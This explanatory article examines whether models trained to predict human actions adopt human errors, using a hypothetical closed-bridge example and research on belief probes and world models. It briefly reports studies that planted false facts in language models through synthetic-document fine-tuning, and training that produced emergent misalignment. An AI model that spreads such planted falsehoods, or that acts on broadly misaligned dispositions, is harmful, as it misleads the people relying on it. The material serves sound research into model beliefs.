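# Whether predicting human actions makes a model adopt human beliefs and errors

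## What it means for a model to adopt a human error

An action predictor is a statistical model that estimates what a person will do or say in a given situation. Developers train these models on records of human behaviour, such as moves from online chess games, drivers' routes and written sentences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also start out as action predictors, because in the first stage of training they learn to guess the next word in text written mostly by humans.

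People often act on false beliefs, so a model that predicts them well will also predict their mistakes, and training rewards it for doing so. The model might come to hold the false beliefs itself, or it might represent them as other people's and keep a separate, more accurate picture of the world. Whether it has adopted the errors depends a good deal on what "adopting an error" means, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

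### How an action predictor learns

A training example is a pair: a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that someone took in it. Given the situation, the model outputs a probability $q(a \mid s)$ for every available action. The usual measure of its failure is the cross-entropy loss, which averages, over all $n$ examples, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did:

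$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, in many small steps, to bring this figure down.

Suppose ten drivers in the same situation choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and seven choose the bridge. A model that gives the bridge a probability of 0.7 has a loss of $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3)$, or about 0.61, and no other probability gives a lower loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.93. These losses would be the same if the bridge had been closed that morning and all seven drivers had made a mistake, because the formula has no term for whether an action made sense. A model that put 0.95 on the tunnel because it was the sensible choice would have a loss of 2.11, the highest of the four.

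In next-word prediction, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the token that the writer put next. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which a program splits the text. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) explain. Training a system to copy recorded choices is called behaviour cloning, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats language modelling as an instance of it. Each token is an action that is added to the text, and the longer text is the next situation.

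Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe the ideal outcome of this training. If one of the candidate models matches the distribution of the data, the trained model's distribution approaches it as the number of examples grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between the two (a standard measure of how much distributions differ) is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of examples. When this distance is small, the two distributions must also have nearly the same average on any score between 0 and 1. If true statements score 1 and false ones score 0, text sampled from the model will therefore contain falsehoods about as often as the human text did. Real models can't match all human writing perfectly, and Rohatgi and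 colleagues show that the mismatch can then grow with the length of the text. These results cover only the model's outputs and leave open what happens inside it.

### From the world to an action

In a hypothetical town, most commuters cross the river by a bridge. One evening engineers close it, and the council announces the closure on local radio. The next morning, many commuters who have not heard set off for the bridge, meet a barrier and turn back. Those who have heard take a tunnel upstream. A traffic model trains on logs of such mornings, which record the time and each driver's home, workplace and initial direction. The logs may or may not record the closure, and they almost never record what each driver had heard.

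Take one of these commuters, Dana, who doesn't listen to the radio. Four things stand in a row:

- the world state: the bridge is closed;
- what Dana observes: nothing out of the ordinary;
- what Dana believes: the bridge is open, as it was yesterday;
- what Dana does: she drives to the bridge.

The closure can affect her choice only by way of what she observes and then believes. If $w$ is the world state, $o$ the observation, $b$ the belief and $a$ the action, and her goals and habits stay fixed, then

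$$P(a \mid w) = \sum_{o,\,b} P(o \mid w)\,P(b \mid o)\,P(a \mid b).$$

Dana's planning is sound, since the bridge is the right way to go given what she believes. Her error comes from the step between the world and her observation, because the news didn't reach her.

Cognitive scientists use the same chain to explain how people infer what others believe and want. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 people an animation of a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far parking spot, and returns to the Korean one. The viewers judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck, which wasn't on campus, to be in the far spot. A computer model that worked backwards along the chain, from his path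 to his likely beliefs and desires, gave similar answers. Baker and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the model in which the student always knows the true state of the world. Because that version cannot represent a false belief, it would have to explain Dana's trip by something else, such as a liking for barriers.

An action predictor may contain nothing like this chain. If it trained on enough mornings when the bridge was closed, it could achieve a low loss by learning that seven in ten drivers head for the bridge.

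### What "belief" means for a model

Dana has beliefs in the ordinary sense, but for a model a thinner notion is enough, namely information about the world that the model represents internally and uses to work out its output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards. It should be mostly accurate on questions where one would expect the model to do well, it should be coherent (so that a claim and its negation aren't both represented as true), it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it.

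A looser test looks only at behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement when asked directly. This test is too loose for an action predictor. A model that imitates commuters on the morning of the closure will consistently output "the bridge is open", since that's what commuters say, whether or not it also contains the information that they are wrong.

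*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes kinds of representation by what makes them correct, which helps separate predicting an error from adopting it. The standard for belief is truth, so a false belief is defective. A forecast that Dana will drive to the bridge is correct if she drives there, even if she does so because of a false belief.

Some writers set a much stricter standard for belief. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a system has beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them on evidence from that world, as part of a general capacity to tell true from false. In Shanahan's view, a bare next-word predictor lacks that capacity, though a larger system built around one, with access to outside sources or a body, might come closer. One can accept this standard and still ask whether a model acts on a human error. It matters whether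 a model routes an ambulance over a closed bridge, even if we don't say the model believes the bridge is open.

### Reproducing, attributing and sharing an error

A model *reproduces* an error when it outputs the mistaken action or statement a person would produce. The output alone is enough to establish this, whatever mechanism produced it. For example, the traffic model reproduces Dana's error if it forecasts that she will head for the bridge.

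A model *attributes* an error when it represents a particular person or group as holding a mistaken belief. One behavioural sign is that its forecasts follow the person's information, even when that information is wrong about the road. If the model is told that Dana heard the radio, its forecast should switch to the tunnel. If engineers then reopen the bridge at dawn without announcing it, a driver who heard last night's announcement will still take the tunnel, so the forecast for that driver should stay the same. The matching evidence inside the model would be a representation of what the driver thinks, separate from its representation of the bridge, that changes the forecast when altered.

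*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from a version of GPT-3, an early large language model. In the prompt, Pat, who had never seen the demonstration before, watched a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and then that Pat is wrong. A model that has the correct fact doesn't always acknowledge a person's false belief, though. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief that rests on a false claim, models often correct the claim without acknowledging that the user holds the belief.

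A model *shares* an error when it uses the mistaken belief as its own estimate of the world in a task that calls for the truth. Suppose a dispatcher asks for the fastest way to get an ambulance across the river, rather than for a prediction of what the average commuter would do. If the model answers "over the bridge" because its picture of the river comes from the uninformed commuters, it shares their error in the fullest sense.

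One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model shares a human error, since the model may have misread the task. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a fuller set of tests for language models in which they had planted false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether a model used the claim in loosely related tasks (code for a smart oven, a maintenance budget for bakeries), whether it kept the claim when told to doubt its training or when a second model argued against it, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements. When they put false facts in the prompt, the model used them in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. Facts planted by further training on 40,000 synthetic documents mostly survived, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept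 that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A model can therefore share an error to a greater or lesser degree, and different tests can give different results.

The extra training in that second method used the ordinary next-word loss, on documents that all contained the same false story. Predicting text can evidently be enough to make a model share an error, at least when the text repeats that error consistently.

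On the bridge example it is easy to see how a model could reproduce and attribute the error without sharing it. The news of the closure has to be somewhere in its inputs or its training data, and it has to use that news for some questions and Dana's ignorance of it for others:

| Question | Model that only reproduces the error | Model that also attributes it | Model that shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
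| Which way will Dana drive? | To the bridge | To the bridge | To the bridge |
| What does Dana think about the bridge? | No usable answer | That it is open | That it is open |
| Is Dana mistaken? | No usable answer | Yes | No |
| Which way should the ambulance go? | No usable answer | Through the tunnel | Over the bridge |

All three give the same answer in the top row, which is why a good record at predicting drivers can't tell them apart.

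Real models show something close to this separation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure, Llama 3.3 70B (an open model from Meta) gave its name, era and occupation in character 98% of the time. But when asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the period's false claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the period's true claims. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity) showed that the false claims had moved only 0.05 of the way from "false" to "true".

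Other kinds of training had deeper effects. Open Character Training, which trains a written description of a character into the model more thoroughly, raised the rate of standing firm to 62%. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. Models trained this way defended falsehoods 56% of the time and reasoned onward from them 82% of the time. The probe readings should be treated with some caution, because a probe may pick up how plausible a sentence sounds, and the readings matched only loosely which statements the model defended. The aether is also an easy case, because modern text is full of the correct physics, which a model playing Darwin can draw on.

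### Two hard cases

Suppose the traffic model only predicts the driver's likely direction, and nobody ever asks it about ambulances. None of its tasks require the truth, so its behaviour can't show whether it shares the error.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because training consists entirely of predicting tokens, any beliefs the model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. If so, there are no human errors about the world to find in it. Herrmann and Levinstein think this kind of argument confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped. The bridge example partly supports them. Drivers who heard the radio take the tunnel when the bridge is closed and seldom otherwise, so a model that registers the closure will predict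 them better than one that doesn't. Training to reduce loss therefore favors representing the closure, even though Dana doesn't know about it.

Researchers could test whether the model represents the closure by training a probe for it, or by adding a new output for route advice and measuring how little extra training it takes to get good advice. Neither test is conclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe built on well-settled questions can track a property such as "believed by most Westerners" instead of truth, and the two differ where most people are wrong. Extra training might create an estimate that wasn't there before. Until someone runs such tests, we can say that the forecast-only model reproduces the error and may attribute it to people, but its forecasts don't show that it shares the error.

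A model may track what different authors believe without having a stable estimate of its own of what is true. Andreas describes a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Some accept one set of propositions, some accept another, and the rest accept everything in both sets, even contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without saying who wrote which. From the network's state at the fifth proposition, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it write that type's propositions 89% of the time. So the network encoded which type of author was writing and used this to produce text that fit that type's beliefs. But Andreas sees no reason to expect a model of such a corpus, taken as a whole, to encode a belief about whether any given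 proposition is true.

Such a network doesn't share its authors' errors, but only because, like a photocopier, it has no picture of the world. A model can therefore fail to share an error either because it has a more accurate estimate or because it has no estimate at all. Telling these cases apart requires a test for whether the model has an estimate.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a test of whether a model's answers reflect a consistent belief. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They then fitted one hidden number per case, which they read as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted answers to questions not used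 in the fit. For the most capable models, it ranked answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%). It did much worse for weak models. A researcher could apply the test to the bridge example by asking a model for the probability that the bridge is open, a bet on it, a route for the ambulance and so on, then checking whether a single number predicts all the answers. If one does, and it is high on the morning of the closure, the model shares the drivers' mistaken belief that the bridge is open. If no number fits, the model has no settled estimate that could be mistaken.

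Even capable models complicate this, because modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning varies from run to run. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model produced. If a model sends the ambulance over the bridge in one run and through the tunnel in the next, it shares the drivers' error in only one of them.

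## What human actions reveal about beliefs and about the world

There is a short argument that an action predictor will end up with human beliefs where its knowledge of the world ought to be:

1. People act on the world as they believe it to be. Once we know what Dana thinks about the bridge, knowing its real condition doesn't help us guess which way she will set off. In symbols, $P(a \mid b, w) = P(a \mid b)$.
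2. Training rewards a model only for matching the action.
3. So the best predictor needs the belief, and has no use for the world state.

If this is right, all the model learns about bridges is what commuters believe about them. When a bridge is closed one morning and nobody has heard about it, the model will make the same mistake as the commuters and treat the bridge as open.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, published as *Richard Sutton*, that language models can predict what people will say but not what will happen. He thinks mimicking people, who have models of the world, is different from having such a model. Patel objected that next-token prediction already consists of guessing what comes next and updating on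 the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, the thing the model should say, and not the world's response to an action.

Sutton also argued that a deployed language model doesn't learn when its predictions turn out wrong. That may be a serious limitation, but it has little to do with whether the model picked up human errors in training. Patel addresses the training data in his follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agrees that what a human was likely to say isn't ground truth, but argues that a model of humans is still a good starting point for learning from real outcomes, as when developers train models on whether their mathematics is correct or their software runs. He also says that whether to call such a model a "world model" is a semantic question. For some purposes it is, but the difference matters to a dispatcher routing an ambulance on the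 morning of the closure, because a model of what commuters would say and a model of the river give different answers.

### What one driver's choice implies

Suppose, for example, that engineers close the bridge on 20% of days. When it is open, every driver heads for it. When it is closed, 70% of drivers haven't heard about the closure and head for it anyway, while the other 30% take the tunnel.

If the closure is in the model's input, the best probability it can give to the bridge on a closed day is 0.7. A model that assumed drivers know whatever the engineers know would give 0. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, a single uninformed driver choosing the bridge would make the loss infinite. So a model that replaces people's beliefs with the truth predicts their actions very badly, and to that extent the argument is correct.

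But the model needed the closure to arrive at 0.7. Without it, the best available forecast is the overall rate, which is the same every day:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$$

The average loss per driver is then about 0.227, against 0.122 for a model that is given the closure. Adding the world state cuts the loss nearly in half because step 3 holds only for a model that already has each driver's beliefs. With a list of who heard the radio, a model could predict every driver in this town perfectly, and information about the closure would not improve its predictions. The logs contain no such list, and when the beliefs are missing, the world state is one of the best clues to them.

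The inference also runs backwards, from actions to the bridge. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is closed, given that one driver is heading for it, is

$$P(\text{closed} \mid \text{bridge}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.94} = \frac{0.14}{0.94} \approx 0.15.$$

That is a small step down from 20%, because most drivers would head for the bridge either way. One detour, by contrast, makes the closure certain, since nobody in this town detours on an open day. (Real towns are messier. If 2% of uninformed drivers take the tunnel for reasons of their own, one detour raises the estimate to about 80%, and a second detour to 98%.)

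Now suppose the council never announces closures, so that no driver has heard. Everyone heads for the bridge on open and closed days alike:

| What the log shows | Chance of closure if 30% hear | Chance of closure if nobody hears |
|---|---|---|
| No drivers yet | 20% | 20% |
| One driver heading for the bridge | 15% | 20% |
| Ten drivers, all heading for the bridge | 0.7% | 20% |
| One detour | 100% | Never happens |

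In the right-hand column, the estimate would stay at 20% even after a million drivers. The 20% itself has to come from another source, such as the engineers' records, because nothing in the driving log would show that the bridge ever closes. Training doesn't reward a model for representing the closure, since the model can forecast every driver perfectly without doing so.

The figure for ten drivers assumes that each had an independent chance of hearing the news. If all ten get their news from the same colleague, they count as one driver, and the estimate stays at 15%.

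### When more data of the same kind cannot help

The town where nobody has heard is an instance of a general result. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two ways the world might be, and let $D$ be everything in the training data. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid D)}{P(w_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid w_1)}{P(D \mid w_2)} \times \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}.$$

If the data are equally likely in both worlds, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds end up where they started.

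This doesn't depend on the model using Bayes' rule. A trained model is determined by its data, its design and some random numbers. If each possible dataset is as likely in one world as in the other, then so is each possible trained model. Suppose the model answers "closed" with probability $p$ when the bridge is closed. It must also answer "closed" with probability $p$ when the bridge is open, so it is right there with probability $1-p$. Its accuracy averaged over the two worlds is exactly one half, whatever $p$ is. This holds for any number of parameters, so a larger model does no better. If a model happens to favor the right answer, that is due to its design rather than the data, because the same data would leave it just as confident of that answer in the other world, where it is wrong.

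However, even a small departure from this condition means the two worlds no longer produce the same logs. If one driver in a thousand hears about the closure and takes a detour, logs from about 3,000 drivers have a 95% chance of including at least one detour. More data would then help distinguish the two worlds, but a bigger model alone would not.

Ties can also occur in less obvious cases. In a second hypothetical town, the bridge never closes, but on 20% of mornings a false rumour of a closure reaches 30% of drivers, who believe it and take the tunnel. A log of initial directions from this town looks exactly like a log from the first. So treating one detour as certain evidence of a closure assumes that people detour only when the bridge is really closed. Strictly, the log shows only that on some mornings something led some drivers to avoid the bridge. It is evidence for a communication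 act (someone saying that the bridge was closed), but it doesn't establish whether the statement was true.

Recorded outcomes would distinguish the two towns. If the log followed each car for another ten minutes, it would show drivers turning round at the barrier in the first town and crossing the river in the second. Even a very incomplete record would be enough. With 1,000 commuters, 700 drive to the barrier on a closed morning, so a log that catches only 1% of their U-turns would record seven on average and miss them all on fewer than one in a thousand closed mornings. Outcomes also show where the first step of the argument fails, because how far Dana gets depends on the bridge, even though her direction depends on her beliefs.

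Dissenters' actions also reveal facts about the world, provided that their dissent depends on those facts. In the first town, the closure could be inferred from people's actions only because 30% of them had heard the radio. A man who takes the tunnel every day because he hates heights provides no evidence about the closure.

People with a different source of information about the same thing can settle cases that ordinary dissenters can't. For example, a woman who lives beside the river can see the bridge from her kitchen, so she takes the tunnel when the bridge is really closed and drives across when the closure is only a false rumour. Radio listeners behave the same way in both cases, so a model can't tell from their actions whether the bridge is closed, however many listeners it observes. It can tell from her choice alone if it has some way to know where she lives.

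A person's choices don't reveal her beliefs either, unless one assumes that she values an outcome equally in every state of the world. Economists have long known this, and it is a problem for the argument that the model learns beliefs in place of facts. If Dana turns down a bet that pays out when the bridge is open, she may doubt that it is open, or she may care less about money on open days because she has no taxi to pay for. Tsakas (2023) solves this problem in *Belief identification by proxy* by adding a further variable in which the person has no stake once the state of the world is fixed. Her beliefs about that variable in each state are enough to recover her beliefs about the state. Here too the solution is a different kind of data, because a model can match actions perfectly and still be wrong about both the world and what people believe about it.

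Language models can learn more about the world than the traffic model can, because so much text records outcomes. A chemist writes the results section after looking at the flask, so predicting the next word of an honest report means predicting what happened in the flask. Sutton's distinction between what a person would say and what would happen is sharp only when what the person says doesn't depend on what happens. The distinction still matters to some extent here, because the chemist chose which flask to look at, and if every chemist misread the same instrument in the same way, all the reports would contain the misreading.

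### One bridge, many drivers

The case against the argument starts from the fact that the world causes most beliefs. Most of what commuters think about the bridge is true, and they agree mainly because they are all thinking about the same bridge. A model can therefore use the state of the world to predict many people at once efficiently.

In the bridge example, a model can forecast much better by keeping track of one extra fact, whether today is a closure day. Suppose the model reads the log of 1,000 commuters in order and forecasts each driver after seeing the ones before. A model that treats every driver in isolation gives each a 0.94 probability of not detouring, and its losses over a morning add up to 227 on average. A model that also tracks the closure updates its estimate after each car. On a closed morning, there will usually be a detour among the first few cars, and the model will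 lower its forecast to 0.7. On an open morning, its forecast soon moves close to 1. Its losses add up to less than 123 on average. That is at most 0.5 more than the average for a model that knew about the closure from the start, because 0.5 is the total uncertainty about whether a closure with a 20% chance will happen.

The log doesn't record the closure, but the model infers it from what drivers do (or infers only the announcement, as in the rumour case), because this makes the remaining drivers easier to predict. The model must also represent that many drivers don't know about the closure, or it would forecast 0 instead of 0.7. Having one variable for the bridge and another for who has heard is close to attributing an error to the drivers who haven't. The example doesn't establish that variables of the first kind come to dominate a model's predictions as it improves, which is a further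 assumption.

Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the risks of AI, makes a more ambitious case about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPTs are the family of models behind ChatGPT.) He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing a line is easy, since the writer can pick the primes and multiply them. Predicting the primes from the product means factoring it, which for large numbers is beyond any known practical method on ordinary computers. Because the product comes first, a model would have to work out the factors to predict the rest of the line reliably, though the writer never had to.

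Yudkowsky claims that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from making errors. Similarly, an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make could play you on stage and make them at the right moments, without having to be as error-prone as you are.

Yudkowsky borrows an image from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, in which text is a shadow and predicting it well means learning the processes that cast it. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He said that the more accurately a network predicts the next word, the more faithful its picture of the world behind the text. In another interview that year, he told Patel that this world includes people's thoughts, feelings and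 ideas.

Sutskever gave Huang the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. Predicting the name requires following the plot. This is a good example of prediction requiring understanding, but it is less clear whether the model has to understand the world or only the author's view of it, since the culprit in a novel is whoever the author chooses. If a true-crime author accuses the wrong man, the best prediction for the last page is the wrong man's name. A model that understood both the crime and the author would give that name, and so would a model that had learned only the author's theory. Different situations can also lead people to act the same way, as in the town with the closure and the town with the rumour.

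### Whether predicting an error means running it

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that next-word prediction doesn't cap a model at human level, but thinks parts of the reasoning are wrong. Kulveit argues that we can infer little about what a system with limited resources will learn from what a loss function would reward in principle. Such a system has to use its capacity where it gains the most. On this view, it will use hardly any on a person's random errors, which are almost impossible to predict. Systematic errors are worth predicting, and emulating the process that produced them is often the simplest way to do so.

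For example, some children who haven't grasped borrowing in subtraction take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so for 52 − 38 they write 26. A model could predict their answers by memorising thousands of wrong ones, but learning the faulty rule and applying it is far easier, so a model with limited capacity will do that instead.

A model that predicts a child's subtraction error has not necessarily adopted it. A teacher marking 52 − 38 can also follow the child's faulty rule, taking three from five and two from eight, and still know that the answer is 14. A model trained on the work of many children, most of whom subtract correctly, needs both rules and some way to tell which child it is predicting. But if every child in the data made this mistake, the correct rule would never lower the loss, and training would not push the model to learn it. The comparison with an actress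 is too generous here, because she knows better than her character from her life before she took the part, while an action predictor has to learn everything from the actions in its training data.

In the same comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether its most useful thinking happens *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by way of* predicting it. For example, a user can ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict what a person would say while reasoning through that question step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead humans there. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. Models have a lot of tacit knowledge about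 news stories that people lack, but imitating human steps looked like the most useful way to apply a model to most economically valuable tasks.

Christiano doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that if a model works things out by producing the steps a person would take, a flaw common to people's steps is also a flaw in the model's method. It would then make the same mistakes as people even when asked for the truth. This looks like the most plausible way for an action predictor to come to share a human error, since it can happen even when the model has the relevant facts. Training on outcomes can partly correct this. As Patel notes, developers now do a lot of this training in mathematics and programming, where a flawed step tends to produce a wrong answer or a program that fails. Questions about history or policy rarely come with such a check.

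Christiano expects that, in the limit, a model will become capable because this helps it predict, and will make almost no use of the steps a human would take. He also expects AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the question has to be settled by experiment. He is wary of arguments based on how hard perfect prediction is. He gives the example of a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time without learning anything about codes.

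### Predicting orbits without gravity

Sutskever and Yudkowsky both infer knowledge of the true causes from good prediction. Planets are a convenient way to test this inference because they have no beliefs to complicate matters and we know the laws they obey.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as sequences of tokens, about 20 billion in all, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) to predict the next token. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

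Newton explained such orbits by a force between planet and sun, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict forces correctly. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs further on the orbits of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They then had it predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass and did not depend on distance. As a check, they repeated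 the test with a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search returned Newton's law all five times.

The experiment allowed for a gap in the data that could have made the task impossible, as in the town where nobody hears. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so a record of positions can't reveal the mass, which the force depends on. The researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the further training, which left the model to work out only how the force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and got another nonsensical formula.

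A better explanation is that the network didn't need forces to predict positions. The simulator found each planet's position along its ellipse at a given time by solving Kepler's equation, which doesn't require calculating any force. A network that learned "the process that produced the data" might reasonably have learned ellipses.

Later work supports this, after a correction. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original model hadn't learned a good map of space. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. After training, the best linear estimate of position from those tokens had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model couldn't compute the accurate distances that the inverse-square law requires.

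Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, on a simpler dataset with one planet per sun, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own small mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, probes could read the forces at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The model that received 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Keeping only the best predictor would therefore have meant discarding the model with the most accurate representation of the forces.

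The ellipse is a true description of the orbit, so good prediction did lead to facts about the world in this case. They were the facts that helped most with the task. The forces would help with many other tasks, but the model represented them clearly only when the researchers restricted what it could see. This suggests that an action predictor will represent the bridge closure in whatever form best predicts what drivers do (perhaps as "a day when three in ten detour"), and that form may not be much use for sending an ambulance.

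Vafa and colleagues also trained models on move sequences from Othello, a game played with discs on an 8-by-8 board, and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently recovered enough of the board to get the next move right. An earlier paper by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers prove that a model has captured the rules completely if it allows every legal move and no illegal ones in every position, though near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee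 this.

The main experiment in that work used taxi trips, and its history shows why failed tests should be interpreted cautiously. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. The pickup and drop-off points were real, but the researchers constructed the routes between them, so the routes don't reflect any driver's beliefs. The models nearly always produced a legal next turn. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the outputs had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models also did badly when detours forced them off their routes. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having the true street map.

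Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the version trained on random routes and found an accurate map. From its internal activity they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and for 99.4% of them they could read off exactly which turns were legal. The model also used this map. When they changed its encoded position to one next to the destination, the model could respond with the turn that led from there to the destination. It went wrong in the earlier tests because it lost track of where it was. Its training routes started 9 moves from their destination, while the test routes had a median distance of 32, and late in a long trip the internal signal for its current position weakened and got mixed up with the signals for other intersections. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the probability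 the model gave to illegal turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal representations, much like the Othello boards. But the finer distinctions between intersections were still present, and an observer who saw only the outputs would have missed them. The orbit result is better supported than the taxi result was, because Liu and colleagues looked inside the orbit model and found its map of space inadequate. But a traffic model that sends an ambulance to a closed bridge, on a kind of trip it has rarely seen, may well represent the closure somewhere but fail to use it.

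## Which human errors survive training

The drivers who set off for the closed bridge all made the same mistake for the same reason. This is a *shared error*, one that most people in the data make in the same direction, so averaging keeps it. When people misread a number, lose concentration or guess, they make *random errors*, which vary between people or occasions and so tend to cancel in an average. An action predictor learns from data full of both, and it is much better at removing random errors than shared ones.

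### Nine estimates of the same drive

Suppose the tunnel route takes 20 minutes, and two groups of nine commuters estimate how long it takes. In the first group, the estimates scatter independently around the truth, with a typical error (root mean square) of 6 minutes. In the second, everyone says 26 minutes because they learned the route while roadworks were slowing it down. A person picked from either group is typically off by 6 minutes.

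The groups differ once we average them. If everyone shares a bias $\beta$, and each person adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ estimates has an expected squared error of

$$\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the scattered group this is $0 + 36/9 = 4$, so the average is typically off by 2 minutes. For the roadworks group it is 36, so the average is off by 6 minutes, however many commuters it includes. Most real groups fall between these two. If half of each person's squared error is shared and half is random, the average of nine is off by about 4.5 minutes.

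A model trained to give one number with the smallest squared error learns the average, so it drops the random errors and keeps the shared one. An action predictor learns the whole distribution of answers. For the scattered group, it spreads its probability around the right answer, 20 minutes, and a single answer sampled from it will be about as wrong as a single commuter's. A user can remove these random errors by taking the centre of the distribution (low-temperature sampling does something similar). For the roadworks group, the predictor puts all its probability on 26, so the distribution contains no better answer.

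A model can even filter out some of one person's errors if it is trained on many of that person's judgments. Suppose a commuter estimates her drive time on 500 mornings. She wrongly thinks that rain adds ten minutes, and her estimates also vary with her mood. A model given the weather but not her mood will learn to add ten minutes for rain, but it will ignore the variation from mood because nothing in its input predicts that variation. If its input included her mood, it would learn that effect too. So whether an error is random to the model depends partly on the model's input.

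### Imitating a psychologist

The classic evidence comes from Goldberg (1970), who asked in *Man Versus Model of Man* whether a formula that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert.

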